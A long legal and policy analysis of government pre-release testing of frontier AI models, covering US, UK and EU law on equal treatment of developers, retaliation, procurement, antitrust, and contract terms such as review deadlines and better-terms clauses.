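Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion". The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), concerned the repeal of a car safety rule. An agency fails the test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

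Larch's seat on the standards committee, given in return for a data centre, might well fail that test. But Rowan has to meet two requirements before a court will apply it. The first is that the agency's action is final, meaning that it completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. Rowan can still release its model if CAISI declines to test it, so the legal consequences are hard to find. The second is that Congress has not left the decision to the agency's discretion. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court refused to review the Indian Health Service's decision to end a programme for disabled children, because Congress had given the agency a lump sum without saying how to divide it. A small office deciding which models to test is in much the same position.

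The June executive order doesn't help Rowan either, because it creates no enforceable rights. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

An order to withdraw a model, like the one Anthropic received in June, is clearly final, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from this kind of review. If the Commerce Department relied on that act, as it normally does for export controls, Anthropic could have argued only that the order violated the Constitution or exceeded the department's powers. A company that loses its main product could therefore have less legal protection than one that loses a small contract.

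Where this kind of review does apply, it can be thorough, as Anthropic's case against the Pentagon showed. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon's stated reasons for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk appeared to be a pretext. Officials wrote the four-page justification one business day after Hegseth announced the decision, and their account of the danger later changed. Regulations required an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the official negotiating Anthropic's contract provided it instead. The day after the designation became final, he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

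Lin also treated part of Hegseth's social media post as a final agency action, because it told military contractors to immediately stop doing business with Anthropic. Officials can't avoid review just by acting informally. If an official posted that no federal contractor may use Rowan's models, Rowan could probably sue over the post.

### Unequal treatment of a single company

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection can cover a single person or company. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), an Illinois village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from Grace Olech before connecting her to the water supply, although it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her claim go ahead. A claimant must show that officials intentionally treated it differently from others in a similar situation and that there was no rational basis for the difference.

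Eight years later, *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* ruled out such claims by public employees. The Court reasoned that managers have to make subjective judgements about individuals, and that treating people differently is an accepted consequence. Some lower courts have extended this rule to government contractors. Choosing a research partner involves the same sort of judgement, so *Engquist* would probably defeat Rowan's complaint about being left out.

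*Engquist* is less of an obstacle when officials order a company to withdraw a product, because they are exercising power over the public rather than managing their own staff or suppliers. Anthropic could have pointed out that GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. But the government would need only a plausible reason for treating the two differently, and a fear of a broader bypass would probably be enough. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also think litigation over limits on releasing models is unlikely to raise equal protection issues.

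### Punishment for speech

A developer has a better chance in court if it can show that officials punished it for criticising them. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county ended its contract with a rubbish haulier who had often criticised the county board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from this kind of retaliation, subject to the government's interests as a customer. It left open whether companies with no existing relationship with the government have the same protection. So a developer that CAISI drops would have a stronger claim than one it never invited, though Lin cited an appeals court decision that covered a refusal to award contracts.

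Lin applied a three-part test to Anthropic's claim. The company had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could then have won by proving it would have acted the same way regardless of the speech, but Lin found it had not proved this. Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and the Pentagon's memo said the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

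In the same dispute, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The two rulings differ partly because they concern different statutes. The statute in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, while the one in the D.C. Circuit's case covers manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the statutes' different wording can't explain why one court found punishment for speech and the other found a disagreement over terms.

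This disagreement matters for testing agreements. Suppose CAISI insists on the right to publish its results, and Rowan refuses, explains why in a newspaper and loses its place. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, Rowan would have no speech claim, because it lost its place for refusing the term. Rowan might do better before Lin, but it would need good evidence that officials meant to punish it for the article. That evidence would be hard to find, because most officials don't announce a punishment on social media before completing the formal process.

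Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also argues that the court turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potential means of coercion. CCIA is a technology trade association whose members sell to the government, so it has an interest in a narrow reading of the law, but the worry is reasonable. A supplier that openly limits how a customer may use its product is different from a saboteur, and the ruling lets the Pentagon treat them alike.

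Neither decision is likely to be final. Anthropic has asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, Constantin reported in October (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Morse thinks they probably will, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

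Anthropic also argued that it should have had a hearing before the government acted. Lin agreed, because the government had publicly damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to be considered for federal work. The D.C. Circuit held that the government could provide the hearing afterwards because it needed to act quickly. Rowan couldn't make this argument if CAISI had quietly turned it down, but it might be able to if officials had publicly called Rowan dangerous and formally barred it from federal contracts. Even if Rowan won, it would be entitled only to a fair hearing and not to a testing agreement. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

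### Informal pressure

Officials can also get what they want by threatening action they never take. The leading case is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it because it supported gun rights, and had offered one insurer leniency on unrelated violations if it complied. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. An official violates the First Amendment by doing something that people could reasonably understand as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's tone and powers, how the recipient understood the message, and whether it mentioned consequences.

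The White House's request to OpenAI in June meets part of this test. The government clearly had power over the company, as the order against Anthropic that month had shown. No explicit threat is known. A bigger obstacle to applying *Vullo* is that it protects speech, and officials wanted to delay a product.

OpenAI could reply that releasing a model is speech, but that argument is uncertain. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. They also expect a properly designed approval scheme to survive a free speech challenge. A developer would have a much better case if its chief executive criticised the president and officials responded by pressing a cloud company to stop hosting its models.

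Mark and Scher argue that Congress would have to pass a law before an agency could require approval for new models. A developer could therefore also challenge the present reviews by arguing that they are compulsory in practice and that no statute authorises them. It would first have to persuade a judge that it had no real choice, which would be difficult if it had agreed in writing and told its customers that it was cooperating.

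*Vullo* also shows that a company may gain little from winning. In 2025 a lower court held that Vullo was immune from damages anyway, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A developer that sued might establish a useful principle, but only after several years and many new models, and after falling out with the officials who review its products.

### Procurement and subsidies in Britain and the European Union

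Britain's Procurement Act 2023 covers contracts "for pecuniary interest", meaning that the supplier gets something of value. A memorandum of understanding is normally not a contract. If a company promises free help and the government promises nothing definite in return, there is no pecuniary interest either.

EU law uses the same phrase, and the EU's Court of Justice considered it in *Tax-Fin-Lex* (2020). A company offered to supply Slovenia's interior ministry with a legal database for €0, and argued that winning the contract would help it attract other customers. The court held that this benefit was too uncertain to count as payment. The credibility a developer gains from government testing is just as uncertain, so the same reasoning would keep most unpaid testing agreements outside procurement law.

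The rules do apply when a department buys something, and for services bought by central government they apply in full above roughly £135,000. The department must then treat suppliers alike unless a difference between them justifies treating them differently. If it talked to some suppliers while planning the purchase, it must make sure that this doesn't give them an unfair advantage, and must exclude any supplier whose advantage it can't remove. A losing bidder can sue, but must usually do so within 30 days.

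The British memoranda could expose later purchases to legal challenge. Suppose Larch's engineers spend a year under a memorandum helping a department work out how it might use AI, and the department then advertises for almost exactly what Larch sells. Rowan could challenge the purchase, though not the memorandum. The department could protect itself by publishing what Larch had learned and giving all bidders enough time to bid. To buy from Larch without a competition, it would have to show that one of the act's limited exceptions applied, for example that only Larch could supply the product.

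Subsidy law could also apply. The Subsidy Control Act 2022 defines a subsidy as support from public resources that gives particular businesses an economic advantage and could affect competition or investment. The act expressly covers services as well as cash, so several weeks of free security testing by leading British specialists might count, especially if the company would otherwise have paid a private firm for it.

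Rowan could take this argument to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, but I wouldn't expect it to succeed.

The government could reply that it tests models to protect the public and that any benefit to the company is incidental. The act also exempts subsidies given to safeguard national security and, in most cases, support worth up to £315,000 over three years. A challenge would be stronger if it concerned cheap land or electricity for a data centre that a minister had discussed alongside the memorandum. The EU's state aid rules are similar, except that a government normally needs the European Commission's approval before it gives aid.

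### Is there a general duty of equal treatment?

British courts can strike down an irrational decision, but they don't recognise equal treatment as a separate legal rule. The Supreme Court settled this in *Gallaher v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018), which also involved agreements between companies and a public body. Several firms had settled a tobacco price-fixing case early and accepted penalties. The regulator assured one of them that it would benefit if other companies won their appeals. When they won, the regulator repaid that firm but refused to repay Gallaher, which had no such assurance. The court held that the regulator had a rational reason to treat the firms differently and didn't have to repeat its mistake for everyone.

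A developer that learns that a rival has better terms with UK AISI would face the same difficulty. The institute could say that the rival negotiated harder, had a riskier model or signed at a different time, and any of these reasons would probably be rational.

EU law is stricter in principle, because EU institutions must treat comparable situations alike unless they can objectively justify a difference. But *Arcelor* (2008) shows that this still leaves them considerable discretion. The steel company complained that the EU's carbon trading scheme covered steel but not chemicals or aluminium. The Court of Justice agreed that the industries were comparable but accepted that a new scheme could start with a manageable number of plants. The Commission could defend starting with the largest AI developers on similar grounds, though it would need evidence for where it drew the line.

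### When rivals agree with one another

A developer that promises CAISI four weeks of testing may break competition law if it also makes that agreement with its competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts find some agreements illegal almost automatically, including those to fix prices or limit output, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others.

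An agreement among rivals to delay their next models would be legally risky because it limits what customers can buy. Good intentions may not be a legal defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous and left that question to Congress. Approval from officials is not enough either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies said the government had known about and gone along with their scheme to support petrol prices. The Court held that this gave them no immunity.

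Agreements on technical safety are easier to defend, especially if each company remains free to do more. The four commitments in the September accord include nothing about prices or release dates, and companies are generally protected when they jointly ask the government for a policy. The regular meetings on standards are riskier. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a standards association's annual meeting with 230 recruits to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. They lost the antitrust case that followed, although they had won the vote by 394 to 390. If six AI companies wrote a standard to suit closed models without a good technical reason, an excluded open-model developer could have a similar claim.

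Two European Commission decisions suggest which agreements between competitors are lawful. In 1999 the Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because the savings in electricity outweighed the loss of choice. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. AI developers could probably agree to test for at least two weeks, but they should not agree on a maximum.

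### Section 708 as a working precedent

The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, also has a procedure for competitors that need to cooperate in an emergency. Section 708 lets the president, or an official delegated by the president, bring companies together to make voluntary agreements. Companies that follow the rules have a defence against antitrust lawsuits.

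The procedure has several safeguards:

- The president must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparedness.
- The government must publish notice of a meeting to develop an agreement at least seven days ahead. A government official chairs it, with representatives of the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission present.
- Outsiders can submit their views and normally attend, though the government can close a meeting to protect secrets. Somebody must keep a full transcript.
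- The responsible official must certify that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve its purpose, and must publish that finding.
- An agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it, and the antitrust agencies monitor it in the meantime.

A company loses the defence if it acts in order to break the antitrust laws, and it has to prove that it stayed within the agreement.

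The government has used the procedure for decades to arrange commercial shipping for the armed forces. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it for an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies during the pandemic. Under official supervision, competing companies could coordinate where scarce masks and gowns went.

The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a threat from AI models that can hack power companies or banks could plausibly qualify. An agreement might let developers share details of a dangerous weakness, or hold back similar models for a few weeks while network defenders make repairs. Zuckerberg's accord followed none of the steps in section 708, so its signatories can't rely on that section if someone sues them over the accord. That doesn't make the accord illegal, but it gives the companies a reason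 to be cautious about adding commitments on release dates.

Under Section 708, a small developer could learn about a meeting, object to a draft agreement and read the reasons for approving it, which is much more than it could do under the August 2026 framework. But the procedure doesn't entitle every developer to join or require equal burdens. It would also be slow for this industry, though officials could prepare a general agreement in advance and activate parts of it when needed, as they did with medical supplies.

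### Where officials remain free to choose

An American testing body or a British minister can choose partners without first publishing a criterion. The testing body can start with the most capable model, the most willing company or the company whose engineers it already knows. It can leave out foreign developers, test one model for two weeks and another for five, and usually reject a company without giving reasons. The minister can sign a memorandum with a company because it has a large office in London. A rival that complains will usually have to prove a bad motive, and only the government holds the documents it would need.

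The data centre deal described at the start would be a harder case. If a British minister gave Larch its seat on the standards committee to win votes, a court could overturn the decision. The House of Lords made this clear in *Porter v Magill* (2001), a case about a London council that sold homes in marginal wards for electoral advantage. In the United States, Rowan could try a claim under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires many official advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in the views they represent, though American courts disagree about whether they can enforce that requirement. If the minister simply believed that the data centre would be good for the country, Rowan would probably lose in either place.

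## Contract terms that treat developers alike

Courts will rarely help a developer that a government treats worse than its rivals, so most of its protection must come from the agreement itself and the rules for offering it. AI agreements so far contain few such protections. Telephone companies, cigarette makers and drug firms have operated under many of them for decades, and have found ways around some.

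### The same document for everyone

A government can write one testing agreement, publish it and offer it unchanged to every developer. Each company then gets the same review, however good its lawyers are, and its rivals can read the terms. NIST did something like this in 2023, when it offered members of its consortium a standard type of research agreement. British universities and businesses have had the Lambert toolkit, a free set of model research contracts, since 2005, though they can edit the contracts as they like.

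The White House changed which models its voluntary commitments covered between July and September 2023, but a reader would have had to compare the two texts closely to notice. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes the September commitments as "mirroring" those of July, which is nearly right. A government that allows changes to its standard agreement should therefore publish a list of them.

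Contracts with identical wording can still require different amounts of work from developers, especially if they promise only "access" to a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommend common names for the levels of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model prompts and read its answers. With white-box access, the tester can also examine the weights and other internals, and grey-box access falls between the two. If CAISI named the level in its contracts, it could show that it had asked the same of Google as of xAI. A standard agreement fits nobody perfectly, though, and officials who want to improve a clause have to persuade every signatory instead of one.

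Officials can still favour some developers by choosing who receives the document. An automatic offer would require the agency to send it to every developer past a published threshold of the agency's choosing, and to publish the replies. The EPA came close to this in its 33/50 Program by writing first to the 600 companies with the largest releases of toxic chemicals. If CAISI had worked this way, the public would know whether Meta turned down a testing agreement or was never offered one.

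The main cost is hiring more testers. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, thinks the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is ten times its present budget. Until CAISI gets more money, an automatic offer would mostly create a queue, and officials would decide who went first. They would need a published rule for that decision too, such as starting with the model that scored highest on a short screening test.

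Developers that are below the threshold, or unsure whether they have passed it, need a way to join without an invitation. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model under the August framework. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the September accord addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models in general. But neither its four commitments nor its promise of regular meetings includes a way for a seventh company to sign, so the accord also leaves other developers unsure how to join.

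CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to work with industry but never published clear criteria for membership. The first members came largely from the biggest cloud and security companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists. CISA's own advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join.

The 1998 settlement between 46 American states and the largest cigarette makers let any other manufacturer join, and dozens did. Those that joined within a short initial window owed payments only if their market share grew past a set level, while later ones paid on everything they sold. An agreement open to all can therefore still favour incumbents. Letting any developer join may also attract companies that want the publicity more than the testing, so the agency should be free to give a weak model a very short check.

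A minimum-participation clause tackles free-riding by delaying everyone's obligations until enough developers have signed. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only once 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

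The last developer needed to bring an AI agreement into force could bargain in the same way, which is a reason to set the minimum below full membership. The clause also makes each company's promise depend on its rivals' promises, which antitrust lawyers would want to examine closely.

### The 14-day and the 30-day review

A better-terms clause, which trade lawyers call a most-favoured-nation clause, gives every signatory any better terms that the government grants to one of them. Suppose developer Y has accepted a 30-day review in an agreement with this clause, and developer X, whose model is just as dangerous, negotiates a 14-day review. Y's review then falls to 14 days as well. Both developers now have the same review period, but the government has lost more than half its time to review Y's model.

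Suppose the standard agreement also sets a minimum of 21 days, which officials can't negotiate away. The lowest X can bargain down to is then 21 days, and the clause gives Y 21 days too.

| Terms | X's review | Y's review | Total testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause, no minimum | 14 days | 30 days | 44 days |
| Better-terms clause only | 14 days | 14 days | 28 days |
| 21-day minimum only | 21 days | 30 days | 51 days |
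| Clause and 21-day minimum | 21 days | 21 days | 42 days |

Suppose each model has a serious flaw that takes 18 days to find. Without either term, the testers find the flaw in Y's model but miss the one in X's. With only the clause, they miss both flaws. With both the clause and the minimum, they find both.

The clause does more damage when there are more signatories. If four other developers have 30-day reviews, giving X a 14-day review means the testers lose 16 days with X's model and a total of 64 days with the others' models. An official who understands this will resist X's request much harder, so the clause may prevent the concession altogether.

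The clause will probably make 21 days the review period for everyone, because once one company gets that minimum, the others will get it too. Officials should therefore choose a minimum they would accept for every company. They could let testers finish early when a model turns out to be harmless, as long as they record why.

American telephone companies have had a version of this clause since the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which let new competitors claim connection terms that the old local monopolies had given to others. At first, a competitor could take a single term from another company's agreement. This gave the monopolies little reason to trade one concession for another, and in 2004 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a competitor had to take the whole agreement. An AI agreement needs the same rule. If X got a shorter review by lending CAISI three engineers, Y should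 have to lend three engineers to get the same review.

A company also has to know about better terms before it can claim them under a better-terms clause. In 2003 Minnesota's regulator fined the telephone company Qwest nearly $26 million for failing to file agreements that favoured some of its competitors. An AI testing body would need a public register listing each agreement, any departure from the standard text and any waiver, such as letting a review end early.

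A register would take little work to keep. The index of documents withheld from the Protect Democracy Project suggests that officials already have dated records of the trusted partners they approved. Since 2023 the State Department has had to publish significant non-binding arrangements with foreign governments, unless they are classified. The US government has not done the same for its testing agreements with AI companies.

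### When equal terms are unfair

Suppose that developers X and Y each expect their new model to earn $6 million a month, so a 30-day wait would cost each of them about $6 million. X also sells advertising and cloud computing and has annual revenue of $6 billion, so it would lose about 0.1% of a year's revenue. Y sells only its model and has annual revenue of $60 million, so it would lose about 10% and may have to lay people off.

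If Y's model is as dangerous as X's, officials should test it for just as many days but could reduce what each day costs Y. They could put it at the front of the queue, or start on a nearly finished version while Y is still doing its own checks. According to Nolan, officials asked companies in August for models as close to launch as possible. Testers then see almost exactly what the public will get, but nearly every day of review is a day of lost sales. Starting early and then briefly checking the final version would be a reasonable compromise.

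Small developers may also need financial help. The US Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review most new drugs, but it waives the fee for a small company's first application. A testing body could similarly pay for the computing power needed to review a small developer's model and lend the developer an engineer to prepare it. This support has become more important since Anthropic offered to provide computing power for government tests. If officials come to expect such offers, a small developer that can't match them may look uncooperative. Supporting small developers costs taxpayers money, and officials could give the support to a favourite, so they should publish the rules on who qualifies.

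Duties can also depend on what a model can do. American guidance for biology laboratories has four safety levels, so a researcher working with harmless yeast needs little more than a lab coat and a sink, while one working with Ebola needs a maximum-containment laboratory. An AI agreement might require a two-day check for a model below the threshold, a 21-day check for one above it, and the full 30 days at a secure site for one that can break into well-defended networks.

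This would save a small office from spending weeks on harmless models. But developers would dispute results near the boundaries, because test scores are uncertain and a developer one point over the line will want a retest. De Mooy adds that risk increasingly comes from systems in which several models share tools and permissions, so a score for a single model may be too low. The better-terms clause would also have to exclude differences that result from the scale, or Y could claim the two-day check meant for a weak model.

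Open weights are a reason for a stricter review before release. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, but *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose that control once they publish a model's weights. It would therefore be fair to review an open model for 30 days and an equally capable closed one for 21, and to ask less of the open model's developer after release, when the developer can do very little.

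The August framework reportedly does the reverse by leaving out open models. Sources told Axios that it explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. That disclaimer is realistic, but it doesn't explain why the government wouldn't review the models before release. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). He is probably right about those two Chinese models, but American companies also publish model weights.

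### How a review should end

The June executive order allows a review of up to 30 days. De Mooy points out that the handling of GPT-5.6 left three things undefined: when the period starts, what justifies an extension, and what happens when time runs out. De Mooy would set a maximum period, let the developer release the model by default at the end of it, and allow officials only five possible decisions:

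1. The developer may release the model.
2. The developer may release it under conditions.
3. The developer may offer it to a limited group.
4. The developer must wait for a fixed time while officials get more evidence.
5. Officials restrict the model under a legal power that they name.

Officials would have to give written reasons for each decision, based on published standards. OpenAI's limited preview in June would have been the third kind of decision, and the order against Anthropic the fifth. The government could still have made both decisions, but it would have had to give written reasons for them.

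The order did not rest on a formal test or an agreed threshold, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained, so an explanation would have helped to settle the suspicion of a grudge against Anthropic. In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner imagines a president restricting one company's model while clearing the model of a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Written reasons wouldn't stop a determined president, but they would give the restricted company something specific to disprove.

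American merger law has had a similar default since the 1970s. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and normally wait 30 days, after which they can go ahead unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court. But a company that fears a long investigation can withdraw its notice and file again, which gives officials another 30 days. AI developers would probably agree to similar extensions if they thought refusing would annoy the NSA.

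De Mooy's fourth decision has the same weakness, because a tester who is short of time would nearly always benefit from more evidence. One remedy would be to allow a single extension of perhaps ten days and record it in the public register.

Release by default is also risky if the testing body is short of staff, because a dangerous model could be released before anyone had finished testing it. The deadline gives the agency a strong reason to finish on time, but an office as small as CAISI might still fail. If the testing period started only when testers confirmed in writing that the model worked on their machines, a developer at least couldn't use up the time with a faulty delivery.

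De Mooy thinks a developer that disagrees with a decision should get the evidence and reasoning behind it, with narrow redactions for national security, as well as a stated way out of any restriction and an appeal to a different government authority. De Mooy calls these the minimum rights that regulated companies have in every other field. That probably overstates the rights companies have in other fields, but American courts have required some of these rights even where national security is at stake.

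In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to give up its wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

An AI developer's appeal would have to be much faster than a lawsuit, because a ruling after three months is little use to a company that has already replaced the model. A small panel might have a week to decide. Its members would need security clearances, and so would someone at the developer. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that most staff at AI companies don't have a clearance. A big government contractor probably has cleared employees already, but a start-up may not, so the government should sponsor at least one clearance for each signatory.

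De Mooy proposes modest requirements for public reporting. The government would publish annual figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. It would also give Congress an unclassified summary and promptly announce any restriction and the reasons for it. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress and publish a log of any waivers or extensions. If they kept failing, the scheme would expire or need Congress to renew it.

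The penalties for not reporting are the best part, because officials can easily stop publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while it implemented the June order. But annual figures would arrive too late to help competitors. If one developer got a shorter review in January, a competitor might not find out until both companies had replaced their models. The register should show waivers within days.

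### Keeping testers out of the deals

These terms offer less protection if the officials who run the tests also want the company's investment or products. CAISI's mandate, as NIST describes it, already combines testing with promoting American standards abroad.

More senior officials have also had other interests to consider. After the June order, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House's Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access to its models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. An official at the National Economic Council kept pushing for a friendlier approach to industry. None of these officials had tested the models, though they may all have been right.

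An agreement could bar testing staff from talks about purchases and investment, and require them to send their findings to the developer before the officials responsible for those deals see them. The federal government already separates some of these roles when it buys cloud services. Under its FedRAMP programme, independent assessors report on a service's security and agency officials decide whether to accept the risk. The Federation of American Scientists based its proposal for testing frontier models on that programme. The proposal would also let assessors report "undetermined", which is useful because they might otherwise guess when pressed for a clear answer.

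Congress went further with nuclear power. In 1974 it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, and gave regulation to a new body. Separation costs more, since two offices need experts who are already scarce. It also leaves testers with less leverage, because a company hoping for a contract has less reason to please an office that has no say in awarding it.

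### What officials would object to

An emergency clause could let officials act at once and give their reasons within, say, three days. Officials who had to deal with Mythos 5 on a Friday afternoon would probably say they needed that delay, because nobody can write careful reasons while hackers may be preparing an attack. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, so with a three-day limit Anthropic would have had the government's reasons for the last 16. Officials could fairly ask for longer if they were still investigating, but they would have to say so in writing.

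Semafor made a better argument, that the government is still inventing its methods more than it is hiding them. That is a good reason not to lock a threshold or a scale of duties into a contract for several years, but it doesn't justify leaving out deadlines, written reasons or a register, which are useful however crude the tests are.

Officials are right to keep test questions and any software flaws that testers find secret. But knowing how long a review lasts or who hears appeals would not help a hacker. The register is harder to publish safely, because an entry showing that an unreleased model is in a government building this week would be useful to a thief. The agency could publish that entry after the model's release. Officials should also consider that secrecy leaves American allies guessing how the reviews work, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)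 points out.

The most serious objection is that companies can walk away. The Federation of American Scientists thinks developers may already conclude that the benefits of a review aren't worth the time. Deadlines, written reasons and appeals protect developers, which should make them more willing to stay. De Mooy suggests also letting companies tell customers that a model has completed the 30-day review. This would be fair only if open-model developers could join too.

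Those protections may not be enough for a company that could have bargained for better terms. Suppose X refuses the 21-day minimum and leaves. Y still gives the testers 30 days, slightly more than the total of 28 they would have had with the better-terms clause alone. But they never get to test X's model, and two weeks with it would probably have taught them more than 16 extra days with Y's.

Not every leading developer would behave like X, and Anthropic has asked for rules that apply equally to all of them. But Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy non-profit in Washington, doesn't want to rely on developers' willingness to take part. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that safety standards must be mandatory and that any restriction of a model must follow a fair, clearly defined procedure. If the standards were mandatory, X could not avoid a review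 by refusing to sign.

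## Voluntary codes backed by law

Lawmakers can put duties on every developer above a threshold and let each one decide how to meet them. Officials then publish a voluntary code that describes one acceptable way. A developer can decline the code, as it can a testing agreement, but the duties still apply. Officials don't have to choose partners, so favouritism could arise only in how they draft the code or enforce the law. The European Union has used this arrangement since August 2025. Members of the US Congress have also proposed mandatory duties, though none had become law by early December 2026.

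### How the European code works

Under the EU AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes of any model above a compute threshold, the company must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

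The code turns these duties into steps a compliance department can follow. For example, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the code sets a five-day limit for a first report on a serious cyberattack involving the model. Outside experts wrote the code in three chapters, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

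According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, any provider of a general-purpose model can sign by emailing a completed form to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. A provider doesn't need an invitation, an office in Europe or contacts in Brussels.

A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. The Commission says this means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance in another way. If the Commission fines a signatory, it must take the company's commitments under the code into account when setting the amount. Signatories have also formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. Members can therefore discuss the meaning of vague commitments with officials before anyone accuses them of a breach.

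The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the code itself creates no legally binding duties. A signatory that ignored a step in the code but met the Act's requirements in some other way would break its promise without breaking the law.

In practice, the code is the standard even for a developer that rejects it. A developer that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, it should explain its measures to the AI Office, for example by comparing them with the code's. It may also get more requests for information and access to its models, because officials will know less about how it works.

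Suppose two developers, Larch and Rowan, run the same safety tests, but only Larch signs the code. Larch sends the AI Office its results in the expected form. Rowan sends the same results with an argument, probably written by expensive lawyers, that its approach is as good as the code's. The burdens are uneven because Rowan pays more for the same amount of safety. But Rowan can remove the difference by signing, whereas a developer that CAISI has not approached can't get a testing agreement simply by deciding to have one.

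The Act requires reporting under the code to reflect differences in size and capacity. Under the safety chapter, small and medium-sized companies can comply in simpler ways and may be excused from some reports. They can also ask the AI Office for help with testing. This could benefit developer C from the earlier example, which had a strong hacking model and $50 million in revenue, but C would still have to assess and reduce the model's risks.

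### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others were small European firms.

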